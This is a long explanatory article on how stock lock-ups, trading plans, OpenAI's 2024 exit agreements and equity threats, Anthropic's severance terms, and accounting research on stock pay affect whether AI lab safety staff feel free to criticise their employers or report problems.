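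Mint reports that employees may sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first results, while MarketWatch lists five release dates in the first 76 days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains most of the apparent conflict. In the 10 November version of the filing, the first-day release covers staff, and the four later dates cover "other restricted shares". Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the December release as one for small investors who own less than 0.5%.

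The amounts support this reading. The first-day release was 10% of the staff group's locked-up stock, so the group must hold about 3.2 billion shares and awards. Another 35% would be 1.1 billion, which fits within the 1.7 billion due for release after the annual results. Staff therefore seem to get 10% at the listing, 35% in early 2027 and the remaining 55% later that year.

Gulf News also estimates that about 22% of the locked-up stock could come free by early May 2027, but that matches the total only through the day Anthropic releases its annual results. If Anthropic reports by late February, the five unlock dates after that would bring the figure to about 37%.

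The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, so someone who sold her 10% at the opening got about a quarter more than someone who waited until the next day's close. According to MarketWatch, there is no way yet to know how many insiders sold. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, well above the 315 million insiders were free to sell.

### Sales that staff must schedule in advance

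After those two releases, most staff will have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule. The plan is a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. US law forbids trading on material non-public information, meaning facts that the public doesn't have and that a reasonable investor would think important. A person who adopts a plan in good faith before learning any such facts has a defence if she has learned some by the time of the sale.

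Companies normally require preset stock sale plans only of senior people. Other employees sell during set periods after each earnings report, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*, written in July when Anthropic was still considering the idea. Anthropic staff will have to set up a plan during a five-day period around the quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before their first sale, twice the legal minimum. These details come from Business Insider and Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser who works with Anthropic employees.

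The rule makes it slow to raise money for a resignation. Suppose the five-day period falls at the start of May 2027. A researcher who sets up a plan on 1 May can sell from 30 June. If she decides to leave in mid-May instead, she has to wait for the next period, perhaps at the start of August, and gets her first cash around the end of September. Someone who sold plenty of stock in the earlier releases won't mind the delay much, but it will be harder for a recent hire whose shares have only just begun to vest.

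Preset plans have an advantage for safety staff, who may often know about serious faults before the public does. Without one, a researcher with material bad news would have to skip one selling period after another. With a plan she set up earlier, her sales can continue while she investigates the fault. She also has less reason to hope that colleagues play it down, because she has already set her sale dates, though she may still get a lower price.

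Greenip told Business Insider that the plans could also let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff. This seems plausible, because a company whose employees can trade freely has a reason to keep news of an accident or a failed evaluation within a small group. Safety work tends to go better when more people know about such things. There is no evidence yet that Anthropic will share more as a result.

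### What this means for a critic

Suppose a researcher has $10 million of vested Anthropic stock and the price stays the same. If the limits apply to her vested holding alone, she can sell $1 million at the listing and another $3.5 million after the annual results. She resigns in March 2027 and wants to criticise the company in public. She still owns $5.5 million of its stock, and the lock-up still binds her because it covers former employees.

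The company has much less control over her than it would have had before the listing. The releases apply to whole groups of holders on public dates, so Anthropic can't quietly exclude one critic, as a private company might from a tender offer. Resigning may make it easier for her to sell once the lock-up ends, since press accounts describe the trading-plan rule as one for employees. But former employees may still face some limits. *Shares eligible for future sale*, model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley, makes resale subject to the lock-up, securities law and the company's insider trading policy. Such policies often continue to cover former employees who have inside information.

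Insider-trading law creates a more awkward problem. Suppose she knows of a fault, not yet public, that will force Anthropic to withdraw a major product. She can't lawfully use that knowledge to sell her shares before revealing the fault. If she reveals it first, she can sell once investors have had time to react, but only at the new market price. A 10% fall would cost her $550,000 on her remaining stock. If she says nothing, she still can't sell while the information is secret and important, unless she set up a trading plan before she learned it.

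The law thus prevents a critic from taking the most profitable option, selling first and speaking afterwards. But speaking may cost her less than the full $550,000, because if the fault would come to light before she could sell anyway, she loses the money whether or not she speaks. Her financial reason for silence is strongest when she thinks the fault could stay hidden until it no longer matters to investors, letting her sell at a price that never reflected it.

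Most criticism probably wouldn't move the share price by close to 10%. Anthropic's shares fell about 9% on their second day amid a wider slump in AI stocks, and one researcher's opinion about long-term risk is unlikely to have as large an effect. An opinion based on public facts also isn't inside information, so a critic like Coxon, who objected to the race to build superintelligence in general, would have little to fear from this part of the law. The problem is greatest for someone with specific evidence of a serious hidden fault, whose testimony would also be the most useful.

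A small flaw in a chatbot's safeguards wouldn't be material to investors in a company worth over $1 trillion, but a fault that delayed its main model by six months almost certainly would be. Many cases fall in between, and a researcher who guesses wrong could face an investigation. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise her not to sell while she is preparing to speak, which keeps her exposed for longer. The same risk applies at private companies, because the US rules against securities fraud also cover sales of private stock.

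### Whether cash frees staff or keeps them waiting

Share sales should make safety staff more independent, since the cash lets them live without a salary and selling reduces how much of their wealth depends on the company. A researcher who keeps $1.1 million after tax from a sale has the equivalent of five and a half years' pay at $200,000 a year.

Leaving before a sale often costs a researcher nothing on her vested stock. OpenAI admitted former staff to its last two large sales, Anthropic admitted them to its 2025 buyback, and Anthropic's lock-up gives leavers the same first-day allowance as employees. The opposing argument is that another sale is usually coming, so a researcher who intends to resign in January may wait for a chance to sell in February, and then for the next one. But waiting only makes sense if leaving would cost her something in that sale.

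Some people do have good reason to wait. An Anthropic employee who left after 20 months in 2025 would have fallen short of the two-year service requirement, but by staying four more months she could have joined a later sale under the same rule. Someone with unexercised options may need the cash from a sale to pay for them before her deadline expires. And where the company can choose whether to let former employees sell, an employee who plans to criticise it can't be sure of being included in the next sale. For most long-serving staff at a listed company, further vesting is a much better reason to stay than the next release date.

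A sale's effect on employees' freedom to leave also depends on who gets the money. A researcher with a million dollars can leave without worrying about rent, and by the thirtieth million, more money adds very little to her freedom. Many small sales open to recent hires would therefore probably make more staff independent than one large sale that mostly pays people who joined years ago. The two-year rules at both companies work against this by excluding newer employees, who usually have the least savings.

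There is little evidence on any of this. Companies treat share sales as a way to keep staff. Wilson quotes Javier Avalos, chief executive of the data company Caplight, as saying that OpenAI employees had held fully vested stock for a long time and that this creates "a lot of pressure to provide liquidity". On this view, people who can't sell get frustrated and leave, so letting them sell some stock persuades them to stay. Avalos has a business interest in the market for private shares, and Wilson gives no figures on departures, but companies probably wouldn't hold so many of these sales if they expected staff to sell and leave.

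The better evidence is indirect. The Census Bureau paper found that moves to start-ups rise after listings, which suggests that cash does free some people to leave. Gong and colleagues found that resignations jump after vesting dates, which shows that employees will time a departure around money. But an employee who leaves just before a vesting date loses stock that she would usually keep if she left just before a sale, so this result probably overstates how many people would wait for a tender offer that is also open to former employees.

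No published study seems to compare departures of safety staff before and after a share sale at a frontier lab. Researchers could make that comparison after Anthropic reports its annual results in early 2027, when staff can sell about a third of their shares at once. A jump in resignations soon afterwards would suggest that people had been waiting for the money or that it had made leaving affordable. Interviews with those who left might separate the two explanations, as might a comparison with people who had already sold shares worth millions in the earlier buybacks and so needed the cash less.

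## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

For several years, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement's terms. Few people outside OpenAI knew about the agreement until May 2024, when Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published two reports on it along with many of the documents. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet, and the documents show in unusual detail how OpenAI made it.

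### The conditions attached to the units

OpenAI staff held their profit participation units through a separate entity called Aestas Management Company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs a sister entity, opens with a warning to unit holders that the entity may never make a profit and that OpenAI can put all the cash into research without owing them anything. Staff therefore couldn't count on regular payments from their units and had to sell them to get money, but OpenAI decided who could sell.

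Piper's second report (Vox, 22 May 2024) describes several powers that these founding documents gave the company over vested units. A former employee would lose her vested units if she didn't sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If OpenAI had dismissed her, it could reduce her vested holding to zero at its sole discretion. It also had complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) adds that the company could buy out a former employee's units at any time at "fair market value".

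That last clause worried people because of a tax form. Former employees told CNBC that with each grant they had to send the US tax authority a form stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take their units for nothing. OpenAI probably couldn't have defended that price, because a claim on future profits can reasonably be valued at nothing on the day of the grant and still be worth a lot years later, when investors are paying millions for such claims. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

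OpenAI's power over the equity of dismissed employees could affect people who had no plans to leave. At most companies, a safety researcher dismissed for her objections loses her unvested equity but keeps her vested equity, while under OpenAI's terms she could have lost both.

New recruits would probably have seen little harm in the 60-day condition. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and employers often ask departing staff to sign one. Recruits accepted the condition when they took the units, but they saw the release only when they were leaving, and it contained much more than a promise not to sue.

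### The termination letter and the release

One set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024) begins with a letter to an employee who has resigned. The letter confirms that her units will stop vesting on her last day and says she must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep the vested ones. Diane Yoon, OpenAI's vice president of people, signed the letter, and there is a second signature block for Jason Kwon, the general counsel.

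The release that goes with it is several pages long. These are the terms that matter most for a would-be critic:

| Subject | What the employee accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Criticism | No disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party, if "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" |
| Secrecy | Never to reveal the agreement's terms, except to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family |
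| Past claims | No lawsuits over earlier conduct, including retaliation and whistleblowing claims |
| Breach | OpenAI could recover her equity, its damages and its legal fees |
| Disputes | Private arbitration in San Francisco, in which the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs |

The ban on criticism had no end date and no exception for true statements. It also covered OpenAI's officers, directors, investors and affiliates, so criticizing Altman personally could have breached it. If the employee told her husband about the terms and he told a friend, she was liable for his disclosure.

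The release preserved her rights under US labour law to act together with colleagues and let her report to government agencies, but she gave up any money she might receive from such reports. A similar waiver appears in a later complaint to the US securities regulator.

In return for all this, OpenAI let her keep the equity that had already vested. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration. A departing employee might agree to stay silent in exchange for severance pay she would not otherwise get, but OpenAI was offering her something she thought she already owned. OpenAI could have replied that the units had come with this condition from the start. She would answer that she had agreed to sign a release of claims, but not to stay silent for life.

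It's unclear who would have won a legal challenge. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who signed the release, later wrote that, according to her legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But an employee facing a deadline would have risked several million dollars by relying on that.

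Signing didn't remove the threat either, because OpenAI could take back the equity if a former employee broke her written promise to stay quiet. Someone who signed in 2021 and still held her units in 2024 could lose them over a critical blog post.

### Seven days to sign

The letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. One employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. A second asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". A week is little time to find an employment lawyer who understands an unusual equity structure, and most people signed.

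After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach. Under the new documents, if he didn't sign, he would not be eligible for future tender offers or any other sale that the company arranged. He would still own his units but have no practical way to sell them.

For a former employee who needs cash, being excluded from share sales has much the same effect as having her equity cancelled. An employee who left in May 2024 and lost access to OpenAI's sales would have missed the large ones in October 2025 and August 2026, and would still have sold nothing by November 2026. Exclusion is less final than cancellation, however, because she would still benefit from the rise in OpenAI's valuation, which grew about tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, if the company ever let her sell.

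Leaving an employee out of a share sale was also legally safer for OpenAI than cancelling her vested equity. Employees think of vested equity as their property, so cancelling it could lead to a lawsuit, whereas letting them join a sale is a favour the company can decline to do. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only company to do so with its private stock.

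To sell their equity, former employees also had to comply with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI", according to the exit papers that CNBC saw. On its face, this condition would let OpenAI bar someone from selling for breaking a rule she had never heard of.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can). He refused to sign the release, even though he believed this would cost him all his vested equity, about 85% of his family's net worth.

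Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported his refusal on 17 May. The departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, prompted the article. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned", and people wondered why former staff said so little. Piper attributed their silence to the exit agreement, which she had seen. But Leike did explain himself on X the same day, accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety.

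Kokotajlo seems to have kept the equity after all. Less than a week after the article, OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the holder had signed. He had also avoided promising to stay silent, although the confidentiality agreement that OpenAI staff sign when they join would still have covered the company's secrets. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a June New York Times interview in which Kokotajlo, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI.

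He had no reason to expect that outcome when he refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, lists others who had not signed the release, including some to whom OpenAI may never have offered it. But most of them had not publicly given up a fortune to avoid signing. His refusal gave Piper a named source who could describe the choice, while people who had signed risked their equity by talking to her.

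His case is also a poor guide to what most people would do. Someone with young children and a mortgage might reasonably decide that the right to criticize the company on X isn't worth 85% of her family's net worth, especially if she has nothing specific to reveal.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

After the first article, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

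On 18 May Altman posted an apology on X. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it but should have. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for their not catching it sooner.

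Piper's second report compared these statements with the signatures on the documents. Kwon's name was on the termination letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. The founding documents for the equity entity, dated 10 April 2023, had three signatures, all Altman's. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company didn't answer directly.

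Altman may have signed without reading every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. He may also have known that the clauses existed without knowing how staff were using them. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter is short and the condition is in one plain sentence. Some of the exit documents that Piper published date from as late as 29 April 2024. If Kwon's timing is right, OpenAI apparently kept using the old terms for at least a week after his team noticed the problem.

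Many employees weren't satisfied. Altman and other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In early June an employee who had just resigned wrote in a large internal Slack channel that his trust in the leadership was "completely broken". According to CNBC, he asked Altman how people could trust him to develop AGI safely when he had failed at the much simpler task of not threatening departing staff.

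The dispute over what Altman knew later reached court. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov was there and made the accusation in a sworn statement, but it is still his own conclusion about what Altman knew. The signatures are stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

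Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity may well be true, since neither of Piper's reports describes a completed cancellation. But the claim doesn't cover the threat to exclude people from share sales. When Vox asked about that threat, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell "at the same price" wherever they worked. The company didn't mention how much they could sell or when, and it had treated them worse than current staff on both.

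### How an unused threat keeps people quiet

Suppose a former employee has OpenAI units worth $5 million, which make up 85% of her wealth, the same share as for Kokotajlo's family. She thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised it in public. Her expected loss from speaking is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000.

The threat should weigh on her more than that, because losing nearly everything would hurt her far more than losing $250,000 each would hurt twenty people combined. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, she would pay about 9% of her wealth, or $530,000, to avoid the risk. Even if she put the chance of cancellation at 1%, she would pay about $110,000. Few people would pay that much to publish a critical article, especially if they doubted it would change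 anything.

The threat to cancel vested equity can work without the company ever cancelling any, because if everyone signs and stays quiet, it has no reason to. OpenAI's record of not cancelling vested equity is therefore what one would expect whether it never meant to use the power or the threat was working well. Using the power might even have weakened it, since a lawsuit could have led a court to rule the clause void.

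Secrecy made the threat more effective, because people who didn't know that former staff couldn't criticise OpenAI could mistake their silence for approval. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that former employees were by then working in government AI institutes and at organisations that evaluate AI models, where other people relied on their judgement of OpenAI. The post estimates that over 500 people may have signed. The true number could be higher, because its list of former staff is incomplete, or lower, because some people on the list may never have signed.

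Former employees disagreed about how much the agreement had affected them. Barnes, who by then ran research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, commented under the post that fear of a financial penalty had never influenced her decisions. It hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She thought signing probably did have some effect, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps her agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. She assumed reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed.

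In her experience, other things did more to stop researchers from criticising labs. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything they had learned on the inside. Labs could also punish critics informally, for example by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critics' friends at the company. Many researchers also wanted outsiders to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

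Jacob Hilton, another former employee, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and had only recently got out of the agreement. He thought that enforcing one would have made the company look terrible, and that the main effect therefore depended on how constrained each person felt. Some people may have felt very constrained, he wrote, while others may never have noticed the clause. He also disputed the post's claim that the release barred anything that might reduce OpenAI's value, and a note added to the post acknowledges that he might be right.

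Others were more worried. One former employee wrote to OpenAI in late May that he and his colleagues could not yet "feel safe from retaliation" involving their vested equity. He asked whether the company would exclude anyone from share sales, and under what circumstances. He had not received an answer when CNBC reported this in June.

These accounts probably understate the effect. Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR, so the company could no longer use it against her. And the people most afraid of OpenAI were the least likely to discuss their fears on a public forum. Still, her account suggests that the equity clause was not the only cause of the silence, because a researcher with no units would have had most of the same reasons to say nothing.

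### The release from the agreements

In a memo to former employees on 23 May 2024, seen by CNBC, OpenAI said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the employee had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce bans on criticising the company or recruiting its staff. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

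The one stated exception was for mutual promises, which stayed in force if OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. In a comment under the LessWrong post, Piper wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably also the OpenAI executives who had left to found Anthropic. These are some of the people whose criticism would carry the most weight. Senior leavers have the bargaining power to get a promise in return for their own, so an exception for mutual agreements tends to cover the best-informed people.

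Some of the release emails said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce any of the agreement. Others lifted only the bans on criticism and recruitment, which left the secrecy clause in place. A former employee who was there in 2017, before OpenAI granted equity, noticed that he could now criticise the company but apparently still couldn't disclose that he had promised not to. He wrote to OpenAI for permission to disclose it, and the company agreed.

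That may explain why so few people announced their release. By the end of May, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had found only five who had. It proposed that everyone free to speak should say so publicly, so that the silence of the others would be more telling. Piper thought the low number was misleading. About half a dozen former employees she had already been in touch with all told her later that OpenAI had released them. Apart from those with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 without getting the email. People who had signed earlier didn't reliably receive it, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

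Barnes questioned whether an email from OpenAI could change the release, since changes must be in writing signed by both parties and the email would have the company's signature at most. In practice, OpenAI would find it very hard to sue someone after publicly saying it wouldn't. The remaining risk probably had more to do with share sales, which the May memo didn't mention, than with a lawsuit.

### Leavers' access to share sales

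OpenAI's past equity sales gave former employees reason to worry about this. The company had held three rounds by March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current staff, and in at least two rounds they could each sell no more than $2 million, compared with $10 million for current staff. A former employee with $10 million of units would have needed five rounds to sell them all. Since OpenAI aimed to hold about one round a year, that would have taken at least four years, while a current employee could have sold the same amount in one round.

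People who had joined competitors couldn't take part in the tender offer and could sell only through private deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to give all participants the same information, which had in the past included unannounced details of its negotiations with Microsoft. This is a reasonable concern, but the arrangement made a safety researcher who moved to Anthropic even more dependent on OpenAI's goodwill than one who moved to a university. Lawyers told CNBC that the treatment of people at competitors might be open to challenge, especially in California.

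OpenAI changed most of this in June, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports.

| Rule | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit per sale | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for leavers, in at least two rounds | The same limit for both |
| Leavers at competitors | Private deals outside the tender offer | Same treatment as other leavers |
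| Forced buyout at fair market value | At the company's discretion | OpenAI promises not to enforce it |
| Too many sellers | No rule reported | Current staff sell first |
| Donating units to charity | Rounds likely to be for current staff only | Not addressed |

The priority for current staff could still greatly reduce how much former employees can sell. Suppose investors agree to buy $1 billion of stock, current employees want to sell $900 million and former employees want to sell $400 million. Current employees sell all $900 million, and former employees share the remaining $100 million, so each sells a quarter of what they wanted to. But the rule applies equally to all former employees, so OpenAI can't use it to single out a critic.

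OpenAI appears to have kept its promise in later sales. In a late 2024 tender offer, former employees could each sell up to $10 million of shares. Fortune (2024) noted that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned. The Decoder put the limit for the October 2025 sale at $30 million, so former employees could sell up to 15 times as much as under their old $2 million limit.

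These changes removed most of OpenAI's financial leverage over its critics. The twelve former employees who later supported Musk's lawsuit against the company did so under their own names, which many of them could hardly have risked under the old terms. But OpenAI still decides whether to hold a share sale, and it can presumably change a policy more easily than a contract. A former employee who doesn't trust the company has reason to sell what she can at each one.

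### Anthropic's severance agreements

The episode led people to ask whether other labs had similar agreements. In mid-2024, a LessWrong user wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He added that he knew of no case of Anthropic withholding vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied on the forum in July that Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise the company. He acknowledged, however, that it had routinely put such promises in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report.

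Severance agreements put less pressure on departing employees than threats to vested equity do, because severance is money they don't already have. Suppose a departing researcher has $5 million of vested stock and her employer offers her $100,000 to sign. By McCandlish's account, she could refuse at Anthropic and lose only the $100,000, whereas under OpenAI's old terms she would have risked the $5 million. However, the secrecy could mislead the public in the same way at both companies, and the people who receive severance include employees the company has pushed out, who may have the most to say about it.

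McCandlish said that people who had already signed were free to disclose the agreement, and he regretted that some earlier versions had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the promise against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns, which leaves some doubt about what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who warned that a model could help someone build a weapon would clearly be covered, but one who accused the company's leaders of dishonesty might not be sure, even if she thought their dishonesty was the main safety problem.

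## How owning stock affects judgement and reporting

A safety researcher who owns her employer's stock might fail to report a danger because speaking up would cost her money. She might also sincerely see little danger in evidence that would have alarmed someone without the stock. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened. The difference matters, though, because a cash reward or legal protection could persuade a researcher who is knowingly keeping quiet to speak, but not one who thinks she has nothing to report.

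Nobody seems to have tested either effect on AI safety staff. Most of the evidence comes from accounting research, where companies disclose their option grants and lawsuits later indicate which companies may have misled investors.

### Options and whistleblowers at companies accused of misreporting

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. It covers 784 class actions that shareholders brought against 663 companies over financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Misreporting usually overstates a company's performance, which raises the share price and the value of employees' options until the truth comes out.

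Cydney Posner, in a summary on a blog of the law firm Cooley, gives these averages for options granted to rank-and-file staff:

| Companies | Options granted, as a share of the company's stock |
| --- | --- |
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| The same companies, from its start to its discovery | 2.49% |
| The same companies, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
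| Misreporting companies with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without one | 2.44% |

Misreporting companies that had no whistleblower granted 78% more options during the misreporting than those that had one (2.44% of the company's stock compared with 1.37%). Their staff also held more options in total, equivalent to 6.14% of the stock compared with 3.47%. Both grant figures are below the 2.49% average for all the misreporting companies, so they presumably come from a slightly different sample. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a financial reason to stay quiet.

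The employees also had little to gain by speaking up. US law now offers people who report securities violations to the SEC between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected, but that programme took effect in August 2011, near the end of the study period.

Posner notes that the study calls its own evidence "circumstantial", because nobody could observe why employees did or didn't report. Richard Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, agreed and found the results "puzzling in several respects". He suggested two other explanations for the extra options, neither of which requires anyone to be trying to buy silence. A company short of cash may be more tempted to misstate its accounts, and may also pay staff in options because it can't afford higher salaries. Or a company may find options a cheap way to pay people once false accounts have inflated its share price.

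Another reason for caution is that these companies were already granting options over 2.17% of their stock before the misreporting began. If the control companies' grants were steady at 1.62%, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the groups already existed by then. The whistleblower comparison is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether employees with many options knew the accounts were false and kept quiet, or whether biased judgement led them to mistake the false accounts for ordinary optimism.

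Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested Sloan's two explanations on a related question. They studied 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016, most with no suspicion of fraud. When rank-and-file options increased, so did practices that make a company's results look better, such as offering customers overly generous credit or making more goods than it can sell, which spreads fixed costs over more units. Neither a shortage of cash nor an inflated share price explained this, although companies short of cash seemed to grant more options.

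This only partly answers Sloan, because Holderness and colleagues didn't study whistleblowing and couldn't tell whether employees or executives had started the practices. The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards, so it probably depends on the level of oversight.

### Experiments on stock pay and reporting

An experiment can assign people different stock terms at random, which removes the problem that companies choose their own terms. However, participants usually only say what they would do.

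*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock with stock that a manager could sell at once. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report if there was a large reward for whistleblowing, and less likely if there wasn't. A manager who can sell can easily protect herself by selling before anyone else finds out, so she may prefer to say nothing until she has. If she can't sell, she has to bear the fall in the share price, but a reward can compensate her for it. An AI researcher whose concern has nothing to do with securities law couldn't expect an SEC reward, so the finding that restricted stock could make reporting less likely is probably the relevant one for her.

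*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report law-breaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. The rewards didn't substantially displace other motives, such as wanting approval. If a gain encourages people to report, a loss should discourage them, though the experiment doesn't show how large the loss would have to be.

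Scheetz, Wall and Wilson found a less expected result in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft still under revision. They gave 211 people who had received stock options a scenario in which a manager discovers that her superior is committing accounting fraud. Options made up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. In some versions, a quarter of them would vest the next day, and in others she had to wait four years. The company's shares were worth $30, and her strike price was either $20 or $40. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

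People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report the fraud, averaging 6.04, though one might expect them to be the most reluctant. People with worthless options and four years to wait averaged 5.80, and the other two groups averaged roughly 5.4 to 5.5, judging by the overall averages. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that an employee with something to lose wants to stop a fraud before it does more damage to the company. They also offer a less flattering explanation, based on the 65% of participants with options about to vest who said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud. Most participants knew that this was insider trading.

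Option holders as a group were no less willing to report than a comparison group of 216 salaried employees (the averages were 5.69 and 5.85). Scheetz and colleagues take this as support for Sloan, but the support is weak because 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some time. Most people in both groups also said they would report, which is easy to say in a survey. The draft leaves out the answers about reporting to someone outside the company, which matter most for public criticism.

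A later paper, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), found that longer vesting periods were associated with more whistleblowing at public companies and less at private ones. If that holds for AI labs, long vesting would discourage reporting at OpenAI and encourage it at Anthropic, now that Anthropic is listed. One study is limited support for that prediction, but it is another reason to doubt that owning more stock always makes staff less likely to report problems.

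### Job loss and workplace safety complaints

The best evidence that people are more likely to report problems when they have less to lose comes from workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated at companies more likely to retaliate, such as those with poor staff relations.

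A seminar abstract for another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that prevented all job losses among whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%. The figure is an extrapolation, since no such law exists, but it implies that many employees notice hazards and keep quiet because they fear dismissal.

Unvested equity should have the opposite effect to unemployment benefits, because it makes dismissal more costly. The sums at frontier labs are far larger than any unemployment benefit, but scaling up the estimate in proportion would be a mistake, because many lab employees have savings that a factory worker doesn't.

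### What a disclosure costs a shareholder

Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% over five days when a whistleblower's allegations became public. A person with $10 million of stock would lose $280,000 in a fall of that size.

The researcher in the earlier example, who joined Anthropic in March 2025 with a $1 million grant, is in almost exactly this position. After 20 months she has about $10.2 million of vested stock at the listing price and $14.2 million unvested. If she discloses a fault and the company keeps her on, a 2.8% fall in the share price costs her about $680,000 across the whole grant. If the company dismisses her, she loses the $14.2 million of unvested stock and about $285,000 on the stock she keeps.

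Dismissal would therefore cost her about 50 times as much as the fall in the price of her vested stock, so even a 2% chance of dismissal would have about the same expected cost as that fall. For current staff with a lot left to vest, the risk of forfeiting unvested stock is a much stronger reason to knowingly stay silent than exposure to the stock price.

A former employee who has only the $10 million has a weaker reason to stay quiet. It's hard to believe that many people would hide a danger to human life to avoid losing $280,000, or 2.8% of that money.

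Her colleagues would lose money too. A 2.8% fall would take about $6.6 billion off the paper value of staff awards at Anthropic, or over $1.2 million per employee on average. A researcher who didn't care about her own stock might still hesitate to cost her friends that much, and they might pressure her to stay quiet. Most warnings would probably cause smaller losses, since a 2.8% fall in Anthropic's value is $42 billion, and the average in Bowen and colleagues' study comes from allegations at much smaller companies.

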